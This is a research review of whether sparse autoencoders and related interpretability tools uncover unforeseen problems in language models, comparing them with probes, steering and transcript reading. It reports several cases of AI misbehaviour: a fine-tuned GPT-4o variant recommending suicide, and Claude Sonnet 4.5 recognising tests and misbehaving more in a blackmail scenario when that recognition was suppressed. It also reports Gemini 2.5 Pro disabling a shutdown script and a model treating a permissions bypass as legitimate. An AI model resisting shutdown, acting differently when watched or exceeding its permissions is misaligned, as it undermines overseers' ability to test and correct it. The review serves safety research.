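Several teams have used simple subtraction to find directions that control emergent misalignment. OpenAI's paper cites a concurrent study by Soligo and colleagues, who took the average activation on misaligned answers and subtracted the average on aligned ones. Adding this direction made an aligned model misaligned, and removing it made several misaligned models behave better. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) uses a similar method with 50 pairs of answers, and warns that the direction may also pick up differences in content or style. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) runs the original and fine-tuned models on the same prompts and subtracts one set of activations from the other. This method needs no examples of misaligned answers, so an investigator could use it without knowing what had gone wrong.

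However, a direction found this way has no label. The investigator can steer with it and observe the effects, but gets no list of parts such as "toxic persona" and "sarcastic advice". The SAE therefore has an advantage here for generating an explanation.

*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) tested the persona explanation without an SAE. Nadaf ran Qwen2.5-14B on the same answers twice, once after a system prompt describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after one describing the speaker as cautious. Because the answers were identical, any difference in activations had to come from the description of the speaker. The differences pointed in similar directions across four unrelated subjects. When Nadaf removed those directions from the activations throughout fine-tuning, misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to zero, while removing random directions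 had no effect. Adding them to the original model made up to 45.4% of its answers misaligned.

This strongly supports the explanation, although it covers one model and the removal also stopped the model from learning the narrow bad behaviour. It is weaker evidence that SAEs were unnecessary, because Nadaf had to choose "reckless" and "cautious" as the contrast, and OpenAI had published its persona latents a year earlier. OpenAI's researchers report that SAEs helped them progress faster than simpler methods did, which seems plausible.

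The same OpenAI paper reports a behaviour that nobody had foreseen. A version of GPT-4o without safety training, which the company used for internal evaluations, sometimes responded to ordinary personal problems by recommending suicide. About 7% of its answers counted as misaligned, and around half of those recommended suicide. The researchers found this by grading the model's written answers, without using an SAE.

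### A rhyme chosen before the line begins

Peng and colleagues' example of a "rabbit" latent in a rhyming couplet comes from *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* by Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025). They studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model that Anthropic had already released, using a cross-layer transcoder, which is similar to an SAE. An SAE rebuilds the activation it receives, while a transcoder predicts the output of one of the model's processing steps from its input. Both use a few active entries from a large dictionary, which here had 30 million. Because a transcoder imitates the computation itself, researchers can trace how one entry influences another and draw the result as a graph.

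The model received the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" and continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Lindsey and colleagues expected to find that the model improvised, writing most of the line before choosing a last word that both rhymed and made sense.

The graph instead showed that the entries for "rabbit" and "habit" were active on the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. Entries for the sound of "grab it" had activated the "rabbit" and "habit" entries, which then influenced the final word. The "rabbit" entries also made comparisons more likely, which helps explain why the model wrote "like a starving".

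The team checked this by changing the activations. When they suppressed "rabbit", the model tended to end the line with "habit" and wrote a different sentence leading up to it. When they suppressed both words and added "green", which doesn't rhyme, the change affected the ending only if they made it at the line break. In a random sample of 25 poems, the model ended its line with the injected word in 70% of cases.

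Simpler methods later found much the same thing in other models. *What's the Plan?* (Maar, Paperno and colleagues, 2026) tested 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. The team averaged the activations at the end of lines with one rhyme (such as "pain"), subtracted the average for lines with another (such as "sick"), and added the difference to the activations at a single token. Most models then produced the new rhyme about as often as they normally produced the correct one. To check that the whole line had changed, the team deleted the first line and the last word of the second, and had the model fill in the missing word. It still tended to choose the new rhyme, so the words before the gap must have been leading up to it.

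This doesn't fully reproduce the original result. In most models the method worked only on the last word of the first line, and a change there might just alter the sound the model tries to match. Steering at the line break had a pronounced effect only in Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui found that linear probes could read the coming rhyme at the line break in three model families, but that only Gemma 3 27B relied on this information. Probes alone would therefore have suggested more planning than there was.

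Maar and colleagues needed far less computing power than training a cross-layer transcoder, which takes days on an expensive chip even for a modest model. But they designed their experiments around Lindsey and colleagues' finding, so they knew where to look. Someone could have run the same test before the transcoder result, because planning was an obvious alternative to improvisation and earlier work had found signs of it in language models. The rhyme result is therefore a surprising answer to a question researchers had already asked.

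### An addition feature that is active on citations

Another result in the same paper is closer to an unknown unknown. Lindsey and colleagues found an entry that is active when Claude adds a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9. They then looked through other texts that activate it and found astronomical tables and academic citations with no visible sums.

One citation was to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, and the entry was active where the model had to predict the year. The journal's first volume came out in 1960, so a volume's year is 1959 plus its number, which gives 1995 for volume 36. The model seems to reuse its addition mechanism to work out the date. When the team replaced the entry with one for two numbers ending in 9, the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998, as expected if the model is adding.

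It is hard to see how anyone would have thought to look for this beforehand. A probe for addition would have needed labelled examples, and nobody would have thought to label citations as sums. Asking the model probably wouldn't have helped either. When the team asked Claude how it had added 36 and 59, it described the standard method of carrying the one, although its internal steps were quite different. The finding is harmless, and Lindsey and colleagues don't compare their tool with another discovery method. But it shows how researchers can find a connection by using a dictionary to list everything that activates an entry, including cases they would never have thought to test.

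### Differences between unrelated models

Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, set out to find unknown unknowns. A crosscoder is another relative of the SAE that learns one dictionary for two models at once. Training favours entries that help rebuild both models' activations, which is a drawback when looking for differences. Jiralerspong and Bricken therefore reserved part of the dictionary for each model and prevented those entries from helping to rebuild the other model's activations.

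The researchers compared Llama 3.1 8B with Qwen3 8B, and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B with a DeepSeek model. A language model described the reserved entries, and the researchers picked out those that looked concerning and steered with them. In Qwen, one entry controlled agreement with the Chinese Communist Party. Qwen normally refused to answer questions about Tiananmen Square, but it produced propaganda when the researchers strengthened the entry and a more truthful answer when they weakened it. A Llama entry had a similar effect on claims of American superiority.

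Earlier work had led the researchers to expect political differences like these, but they had not expected an entry in GPT-OSS-20B that controls refusals on copyright grounds. When they weakened it, the model tried to reproduce texts it would otherwise refuse to, though it usually made up the content. When they strengthened it, the model cited copyright in refusing to give a recipe for a peanut butter and jelly sandwich.

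This is one of the better candidates for an unforeseen finding inside a released model. The researchers didn't know about the difference until the crosscoder revealed it, and steering confirmed that the entry had the expected effect. But anyone who asked both models for song lyrics would probably have noticed that one refused, and OpenAI presumably knew that its model did this. Jiralerspong and Bricken compared their crosscoder with other crosscoders, but their main results don't compare it with a language model that reads the two models' answers. That comparison matters because language models did about as well as SAEs when Kempf and colleagues tried both on pairs of models.

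### Race in clinical notes

Ahsan and Wallace (2025), in *Can SAEs reveal and mitigate racial biases of LLMs in healthcare?*, looked for racial bias, a problem researchers already feared. *Write It Like You See It* (2022) had shown that models trained on clinical notes can carry racial bias into their recommendations even when the notes appear not to mention race. Researchers did not yet know what a model associates with a patient's race.

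Ahsan and Wallace ran hospital discharge summaries from patients recorded as Black or white through two small Gemma 2 models with public SAEs, then trained a classifier to predict race from the SAE latents. The most predictive latent in each model was about African-American identity, as one would expect. But in the passages that activated it most strongly, they also found references to cocaine use, gunshot wounds, incarceration and altercations with the police.

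The authors chose the latent with labelled data, so the search was targeted up to that point. They then got the list of associations by reading what activated the latent, much as in the addition entry. A probe trained on race would have produced a score for each patient, and someone would have had to inspect its highest-scoring examples to learn the same thing.

To test whether the latent affected the models' judgement, Ahsan and Wallace asked them whether patients were at risk of becoming belligerent. Strengthening the latent raised the share of "yes" answers by 51 percentage points in the smaller model and 80 in the larger one. Strengthening latents for white identity changed the share by −1 and 9 points, respectively. None of the models' written explanations mentioned race as a reason, so an auditor who relied on those explanations would have missed the effect.

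These figures may overstate the effect of race itself. The latent also activates on mentions of violence and imprisonment, so strengthening it might introduce those ideas directly. In a simpler test that avoids this problem, Ahsan and Wallace added "African-American" or "white" to otherwise identical notes and compared the answers. The difference was statistically significant in all five combinations of task and model they tested, although in pain management the smaller model favoured Black patients. The test needs no SAE, but it shows only that race affects the answer, while the latent suggested what the model associates with race.

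*A Computational Audit of Demographic Association Encoding in ClinicalBERT Language Predictions* (2026) shows that researchers can also study such associations through a model's outputs. It measures how descriptions of a patient change the probability of words about behaviour and character. The researchers had to choose the categories of words in advance, so they would have missed any association outside those categories.

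Standard labels would have made the SAE much less useful for clinical notes. One latent was labelled "references to vehicle maintenance and repairs", but in the notes it activated on heart-valve replacements. Another, labelled as relating to highway development, responded to "bypass" in the surgical sense. Ahsan and Wallace wrote new labels from clinical text, which seems sensible when applying a general-purpose SAE to a specialised field.

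The latents were less useful for removing the bias. Switching off the main latent reduced the share of Black patients in invented case histories about cocaine abuse from 88% to 46%, while a prompt warning against stereotypes reduced it to 64%. But on more realistic tasks with patient notes, switching off race-related latents had almost no effect in three of five cases and a small effect in the other two. An instruction not to make assumptions based on race reduced the bias in four of the five.

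### What Anthropic's system cards report

Anthropic's system cards, which describe how it tested each new model, include some of the few public accounts of a laboratory using sparse autoencoders on models before releasing them.

Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* compares the model's internal representations at different points in training. According to Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested*, the representations that grew stronger included "fake or suspicious content" and "rationalism and AI safety". They were active when the model read emails that researchers had written to tempt it into blackmail. When the researchers suppressed such features, the model mentioned being tested much less often and in some cases misbehaved more.

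This mattered for the release because some of Claude's good behaviour in tests might have depended on recognising them. The internal comparison added evidence that this recognition had grown during training and affected behaviour, but it didn't reveal a previously unknown problem. Evaluation awareness was already a familiar worry, and the model's output included explicit statements that it suspected a test.

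Anthropic used several tools together for its later system cards. For Claude Opus 4.6, it tried activation oracles, graphs like the one for the rhyming couplet, and SAE features. *White-Box Interpretability*, a page of notes on the company's methods, describes an SAE that Anthropic trained for Claude Mythos Preview, whose *System Card* (2026) came out in April. The SAE's labels include "strategic manipulation", "security bypass" and "avoiding suspicion". Anthropic was therefore still using SAEs, but most of these labels name things that safety researchers already look for.

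The most useful find may be one that involved a newer tool, natural language autoencoders, which turn activations into written descriptions. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in other languages, and nobody knew why. Anthropic reports that the tool helped its researchers find the training data responsible. People could see the odd behaviour without any special tool, but its cause was unexpected. An SAE might also have helped, although the rerun of Anthropic's auditing game suggests that investigators can connect written descriptions to a cause more easily.

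### How many searches found nothing?

These are all cases that researchers chose to publish. Lindsey and colleagues are unusually open about this, calling their examples a biased sample and reporting that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They found entries for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined, either because the model doesn't always plan or because the dictionary missed those words.

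Jiralerspong and Bricken say that most of the entries reserved for one model didn't correspond to a meaningful difference in behaviour. Chance in the training also affected what they found. The entry for Chinese Communist Party alignment appeared in every run, but the one for American superiority appeared in only two of three runs with the same settings. A team that trained only one crosscoder could therefore have missed the American superiority entry without knowing it.

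Even these figures cover only projects that led to a paper. If twenty teams each spent a month reading through a dictionary and only the one that found something interesting published, readers would see one success and no failures. Searches with language models have the same problem, so it doesn't by itself favour either approach. The published cases show that SAEs and related methods can lead to surprises, but an auditor can't use them to estimate how often.

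### Unexpected behaviours collected by reading answers

*Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger collection of unplanned behaviours. Its system, CHIVE, has a model answer each prompt 30 times. A language model reads the answers and flags anything unexpected. An agent then runs 5 to 15 experiments on each behaviour, editing the prompt and measuring whether the behaviour becomes more or less common. In one case, Gemma made a coding mistake, and the proposed explanation was that some parameter names were misleading. If that is right, renaming the parameters should prevent the mistake.

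CHIVE produced thousands of these investigations. The team published four that it picked by hand and 20 chosen at random, which give some idea of how interesting a typical find is. Many behaviours were fairly simple, such as a mistake in code or an unusual choice in a short story.

Karvonen and colleagues then used the experiments to test three tools that read activations: an SAE, an activation oracle and a natural language autoencoder. A predictor, usually Claude Opus 4.8, received a transcript, a description of the behaviour and one proposed change to the prompt, and estimated the probability that the change would affect the behaviour. Some predictors could also call one of the tools up to five times.

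None of the tools improved on reading the transcript alone. This result held across two models, three families of predictors and many attempts to get the predictors to use the tools better. The team chose the tools because they had helped in earlier auditing games on fine-tuned models, which adds to the suspicion that planted behaviours are easier to read from activations than natural ones. Some of the researchers had helped develop two of the three tools, which makes the negative result more credible.

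The tools usually described the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but both were already visible in the transcript. They almost never identified that part of the prompt as the cause of the behaviour. The predictor had to infer this from thousands of tokens of output, some of it misleading. An SAE seems especially likely to have this problem, since a list of active latents doesn't show which of them affected the behaviour.

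This test is about explaining unexpected behaviour. It could not show whether an SAE can find such behaviour or its cause, because the predictor was told what the behaviour was and what might have caused it. The choice of cases also favours the transcript, because a language model had found every behaviour by reading answers. The collection therefore could not include a problem that shows only in the activations, such as a model recognising a test without saying so.

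The result bears on the system cards. When a card reports that a model "viewed its permissions bypass as a legitimate strategy", readers will naturally take this as a reason for what the model did. Karvonen and colleagues think such causal claims are only suggestive unless an experiment supports them. They also point out that most case studies in the cards omit what a careful reader would have concluded from the transcript alone, so it is generally hard to tell how much the tools added.

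CHIVE's screening step is the part more relevant to discovery. There, a language model found many unexpected behaviours without access to activations. Karvonen and colleagues didn't try an SAE at that step. Running one on the same answers and counting the real behaviours it flags that the language model missed would test the case for SAEs much more directly.

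## What did research groups decide in 2025, and have they changed course?

Research groups have had to decide how much effort to put into SAEs without a direct test of what SAEs reveal. The best-known decision came in March 2025, when Google DeepMind's interpretability team turned away from SAE research. The team's position was narrower than a verdict against SAEs in general.

### What DeepMind gave up and what it kept

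Smith and colleagues announced that their team was "deprioritising fundamental SAE research for the moment", meaning research into how SAEs work and how to improve them. The team would keep SAEs as one of its tools and didn't think that everyone should stop working on them, but it doubted that they would transform the study of what happens inside models. It also speculated that the field had over-invested in them.

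The team couldn't check an SAE against a model's true features, so it looked for practical benefits. It reasoned that if SAEs would eventually help with a task as hard as detecting deception, they should already make some easier task possible, or at least come close to the best existing method. It tested them on detecting harmful intent, and linear probes clearly outperformed them.

Smith and colleagues called this result disheartening but said it didn't justify the change by itself. Other groups had also reported failures in probing, steering and unlearning. The few successes that included a clear comparison with other methods mostly came from narrow settings, such as recognising text patterns written as regular expressions, which an SAE can probably learn easily. SAEs also had known flaws, including absorption and latents that stay inactive on many texts that fit their labels. No single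 failure was decisive, because nobody knew which tasks suit SAEs best. But the team thought that if SAEs were a big step forward, convincing cases where they beat simpler methods should be easier to find.

Neel Nanda, who leads the team, later explained that researchers had hoped SAEs would find unknown unknowns, represent each concept crisply, and ideally break a model's activity down completely. The team had tested the last two hopes and was disappointed by the results. Nanda thought that finding unknown unknowns "remains promising but is a weaker claim alone".

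With a complete breakdown of a model, safety researchers could in principle have read through everything it represents and confirmed that nothing dangerous was there, a plan known as enumerative safety. A tool that finds only some surprises can't give that assurance, because an investigator may find nothing dangerous only because the SAE's dictionary has gaps. SAEs could therefore be good at discovery and still deserve less investment than they received when a complete breakdown seemed possible.

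Smith and colleagues were particularly excited about using SAEs for exploratory debugging, or working out why a model behaves in a way nobody understands, as in Anthropic's auditing game. They wanted future SAE research to focus more on understanding and fixing the method's limitations and less on small improvements in reconstruction. The team planned to work on model diffing, model organisms of deception and models that reason step by step. Since model diffing is a form of discovery, the team was giving up on improving dictionaries more than on discovery.

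### The exchange that followed

The post started a discussion on X, which Marks copied into the comments below it. Tom McGrath of Goodfire said he was a bit confused by the decision. He preferred the term "interpreter models" to "SAEs" because he cared about the goal, not the details of the method. He was excited about them because he saw unsupervised learning, which needs no labelled examples, as "the only way to actually learn something new".

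McGrath is right that a probe can't return a concept that its labels didn't name. But his argument supports every method that starts without a target, so it doesn't show that discovery needs SAEs. A language model that reads transcripts and looks for anything odd doesn't need labelled examples either, and one found the made-up user messages in AuditBench that way.

Nanda, the person most associated with the decision to deprioritise SAE research, replied by distinguishing the three hopes, and was fairly optimistic about discovery. He said most of the appealing applications of SAEs were in generating hypotheses and discovery, and he leaned towards making this the central focus of the field, though he saw good arguments either way.

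Marks accepted many of Nanda's reasons but thought that some of them counted against interpretability as a whole. Semantic search over the training data had proved a strong alternative to SAEs in the auditing game he helped run. Marks concluded that the task was less impressive than it had seemed, and that tasks where looking inside a model beats simpler methods are rarer than he had realised. Arthur Conmy, who co-wrote the DeepMind post, had also become less optimistic about interpretability in general and moved mostly to other work on model internals and evaluations.

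Marks and Nanda also seemed to disagree about how much discovery matters. Marks attributed only about 35% of interpretability's expected value to problems nobody had anticipated. He thought most of the value lies in overseeing what a model is doing internally when no available data isolate the part that matters. For example, a model might answer a question with what it represents as true, or with what it predicts the user believes. The two answers differ only when the user is wrong, and the people who label the data may then share the mistake, so neither their labels nor a probe trained on them can separate the two cases.

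Marks's practical example is a classifier that should identify people's professions from short biographies but has come to rely on their gender. In earlier work, he and his colleagues examined the latents behind the classifier's decisions and switched off those that concerned gender, which removed the bias without any data labelled for gender. Marks wasn't sure that interpretability is useful for discovering such a bias, and thought the impressive part was removing a known one. He acknowledged that deleting gendered words from the biographies also works well, which made the example less convincing. Another commenter doubted that labelled data would often be unavailable in practice, since anyone willing to put a lot of effort into interpretability could put it into creating the data instead.

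If Marks is right, much of the case for SAEs doesn't depend on unknown unknowns. In both of his examples, the researchers already know what the problem is and lack only the labels. The 35% is a personal estimate and hard to check, but it shows that someone can value SAEs without expecting many surprises from them.

Another commenter, who appears to be on the DeepMind team, compared SAEs to clustering algorithms, which sort data into groups that aren't specified in advance. The commenter said such methods can give a useful first impression but are unreliable, and that a supervised method will probably do better once there is a hypothesis to test. The commenter thought SAEs could still help generate hypotheses, but found it unclear whether they do this better than methods that work without access to a model's internals or without a large up-front cost.

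Marks largely agreed and said he had always treated SAEs as sophisticated clustering, loosely linked to a model's internal mechanisms. He argued that if interpretability is ever going to be useful, a vague and approximate version should be useful already. In his view, the people who needed to change their minds were those who had counted on complete and highly accurate explanations.

### DeepMind kept releasing dictionaries

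DeepMind's team continued to move towards simpler methods. In a September 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, Nanda called himself "a big convert to probes", which he described as simple and boring but effective. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) reported that the team had given up its ambition to reverse-engineer models completely and now judged its methods on measurable tasks connected to safety. Its main example was Anthropic's work on evaluation awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5, where simple steering had worked better than more complex methods.

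The team also thought it had made tactical mistakes in 2024, when it judged SAEs mainly by how well they reconstructed activations at a given sparsity. It still considered SAEs powerful for unsupervised discovery, but preferred to build a dataset once it knew what it wanted to study. It had also found that reading a model's output could be enough. When Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script meant to shut it down, the researchers read its chain of thought and suspected that conflicting instructions had confused it. After they added to the prompt that shutdown took priority, the model always complied.

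Even so, Google DeepMind released a much larger set of dictionaries in December 2025. *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* describes SAEs for every layer of ten Gemma 3 models, with 270 million to 27 billion parameters. The largest dictionaries have about a million latents. The release also includes transcoders, the related tools that Lindsey and colleagues used to study rhymes, and crosscoders that combine several layers of one model. In the announcement, Google DeepMind repeated that it had deprioritised fundamental research on SAEs and said it hoped the release would be useful to others.

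These positions are compatible, because a group can stop trying to invent better SAEs and still supply existing designs to people who want to use them. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) say they released *Gemma Scope 2* in response to a surge of work that used SAEs to study models. They were less excited about new SAE architectures than about practical tasks such as debugging strange behaviour. The open problems they list include whether SAEs can help auditors find hidden goals and how SAEs compare with simple baselines on practical tasks.

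The team also applied lessons from its disappointing experiments to the release. McDougall and colleagues made the chat-model dictionaries by fine-tuning the base-model ones on real user prompts and the models' own replies, data that the earlier chat dictionaries weren't trained on. They also used a version of Matryoshka training to reduce absorption. These changes should give investigators a better list of features to browse, but the team doesn't report an auditing game or any other test of discovery.

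### OpenAI, Goodfire and Anthropic

OpenAI doesn't seem to have announced a similar change. In its 2025 work on emergent misalignment, OpenAI said that reading current models' reasoning is useful but warned that it might not stay useful, which is a reason to keep tools that read activations.

Later that year, OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* used the same dictionary to look at the latents whose activity fell most after training on bad advice, instead of those that rose. The researchers found that several of these latents related to helpful assistant personas and were causally linked to good behaviour. In December, *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution* (Dupre la Tour and Mossing, 2025) further developed SAE methods for investigating misaligned answers. All of this work started from misbehaviour the researchers already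 knew about, so it is closer to exploratory debugging than to a search for unknown problems.

Goodfire kept the goal of unsupervised discovery but came to doubt that latents should be examined one at a time. For example, a model might represent the days of the week as points around a circle. A single straight direction can show how far left or right a point lies, but not where it is on the circle. In a 2026 post, Goodfire examined how latents can jointly represent such curved shapes and used SAEs to build a method that finds the shapes automatically. This fits McGrath's preference for the goal over the method. Because several latents can represent a concept jointly, someone who reads their labels one at a time could miss the concept even when the dictionary represents it.

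Anthropic has probably gone furthest in developing an alternative. In May 2026, it introduced natural language autoencoders (NLAs), which describe activations in ordinary sentences. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider NLAs especially valuable because they are unsupervised, which matters at the start of an audit, when investigators often have only a vague idea of why a model behaved as it did and can't turn it into a precise question.

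An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 answered some English questions in other languages. When it replied to one in Russian, the NLA's descriptions suggested that the model represented the user as a native Russian speaker. This led the team to training examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the answer in its original language. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues find it hard to imagine what question would have led a supervised tool to the same observation. They add that an unprompted description is better evidence than an answer to a question, because a tool asked whether the user is Russian might guess.

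McGrath had made much the same argument for unsupervised learning a year earlier, but Anthropic was now using it to support a tool without a dictionary. Anthropic warns that NLAs sometimes invent details, so its researchers look for recurring themes and try to confirm them with independent methods, such as SAEs.

Anthropic also continued to use SAEs, which its *Circuits Updates* (June 2026) calls a valuable tool for characterising safety-relevant behaviour. Anthropic's researchers typically find transcripts in which a model behaves in a concerning way, then look for important latents that were active in them. Some of these latents point to broader tendencies, such as distress or evaluation awareness, which the researchers can then monitor elsewhere. The SAE can therefore reveal something that the transcript didn't, but someone has to notice the transcript first, so this process would miss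 a problem that never produces a suspicious transcript.

Anthropic says studying transcripts with SAEs is unwieldy because many latents concern grammar or particular words, and each token adds more activations to interpret. If 100 latents are active on each token, a 500-token reply produces 50,000 activations. Researchers in the company's fellowship programme tried averaging the activations over a whole reply before passing them to an SAE, which would leave about 100 active latents to interpret.

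In one example, the model was asked for the highest number below 100 that doesn't contain a 9, and answered 95. The most active latents in an ordinary SAE concerned numbers and arithmetic, while the most active one in the averaged SAE concerned incorrect answers to number puzzles. In a wider comparison, a language model judged the averaged SAE's description of a reply more complete in 77% of cases. But the averaged SAE's latents identified the right reply among ten only 74% of the time, versus 95% for the ordinary SAE.

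This makes the list much shorter, but it might hide brief warning signs. If a sign of deception appears on five tokens of a 1,000-token reply, those tokens make up only 0.5% of the average. An investigator looking for rare problems would probably want both kinds of SAE.

Public tools show the same mix of old and new methods. In August 2026, Neuronpedia (2026) featured Gemma Scope 2 alongside NLAs, the Jacobian lens and a tool for tracing a model's internal steps. Neuronpedia (2026) also announced more SAEs in several newsletters that year. By late 2026, SAEs were still in regular use but no longer dominated research on reading a model's activity.

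### What does a dictionary cost?

The resources needed to train new SAEs vary enormously. One researcher estimates that $1 is enough to train six SAEs, each with about 16,000 latents, on 200 million tokens from one layer of Gemma 2 2B. Google DeepMind (2025) stored about 110 petabytes of data to produce Gemma Scope 2 and trained over a trillion parameters in total, about 37 times as many as the largest Gemma 3 model has.

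An SAE with 262,000 latents, trained on activation vectors of 5,000 numbers, has about 2.6 billion parameters, because the encoder and decoder each need 5,000 × 262,000. At two bytes per number, the activations for a billion tokens from one place in one layer take up about 10 terabytes. Tools that connect layers are larger still, because their number of parameters grows roughly with the square of the number of layers. Labelling adds little by comparison. At the rate Paulo and colleagues estimated, labelling Goodfire's 65,536 latents would cost about $13.

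McDougall and colleagues describe comprehensive sets of SAEs as costly compared with probes and steering vectors, but investigators can often avoid that cost by using a dictionary someone else has trained. Jiang and colleagues, AuditBench, the sandbagging investigators and the team that rebuilt Anthropic's auditing game all used Goodfire's dictionary for Llama 3.3 70B, which meant they also inherited its gaps.

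The main options differ in when the investigator has to pay.

| Approach | Before the first use | For each use |
|---|---|---|
| Train a new SAE | Collect activations, train the SAE and label its latents | Run the text through the model and the SAE |
| Reuse a public SAE | Little or nothing | The same, using the model that the SAE was trained on |
| Train an NLA | Train two copies of a language model | Generate about 500 tokens for each activation |
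| Prompt a language model | Nothing | Read the text again for each new question or comparison |

A new SAE pays for itself only if people use it often enough. If training costs *F* and each study is cheaper by *s* than it would be with a language model, the SAE breaks even after

$$n = \frac{F}{s}$$

studies. For a rough illustration, suppose training uses 500 million tokens, as it did for Korznikov and colleagues. In the tests by Jiang and colleagues, the SAE method saved about 22 million tokens when they compared three models with nine others each, so it would take about 23 studies of that size to make up for the training. It saved only about 1 million tokens when they compared a single pair of models, which would require about 500 comparisons. This calculation ignores differences in price between models and the cost of training the SAE itself, but it shows why a public dictionary is attractive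 and a new one for a single comparison usually isn't.

A developer faces a different choice because it keeps producing new models. Each substantially different model needs its own SAE if investigators want to read its activations this way, although fine-tuned versions of a model can often share one. An outside auditor who can only chat with a model can't train an SAE on its activations, but can still run the model's answers through an open model with a public SAE, as Jiang and colleagues did.

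Anthropic's new tool takes a lot of compute. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that the main stage of training an NLA for Gemma 3 27B took a day and a half on two machines with eight H100 chips each, or 576 chip-hours. Describing every token of a 10,000-token transcript would mean generating about 5 million tokens, and they consider the tool impractical for anything much longer. They suggest that SAEs and probes might need little enough compute to run on every token during a model's training. SAEs could therefore screen large amounts of activity, leaving the NLA for passages that look odd.

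### Which decisions rested on evidence about discovery?

DeepMind based its decision mostly on grounds other than discovery. The experiments on harmful intent, steering and unlearning all used concepts that the researchers had chosen in advance. Missing features and absorption do make discovery harder, but the team cited them as general faults and didn't measure how many discoveries they prevent. Its limited evidence about discovery was fairly positive, since an SAE had just helped it find the question marks in its own data. The decision still makes sense as a judgement about how to use researchers' time, because discovery alone was less valuable than the goal the team had been working towards.

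AuditBench and the stronger language-model baseline of Kempf and colleagues didn't exist when DeepMind made its announcement, so they can't explain its decision. But they are a better reason to doubt that SAEs are the best tool for discovery than anything in DeepMind's original post, and they give others more reason to make the same decision.

To support the wider change of direction, Nanda cited steering against evaluation awareness, which also started from a known concept. OpenAI kept using SAEs because they had helped explain a known misbehaviour, and Goodfire changed its approach because of the shape of a model's representations. None of these groups appears to have compared how many unforeseen problems different tools find before deciding.

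Anthropic's interest in NLAs is the most closely tied to evidence about discovery. NLAs did better than SAEs in the rerun of its auditing game, and they helped explain a real fault, in which a model switched languages. But Anthropic had planted the objective in the game, and people had noticed the language switching before anyone used the tool, so even this evidence is mainly about explaining behaviour that auditors can already see.
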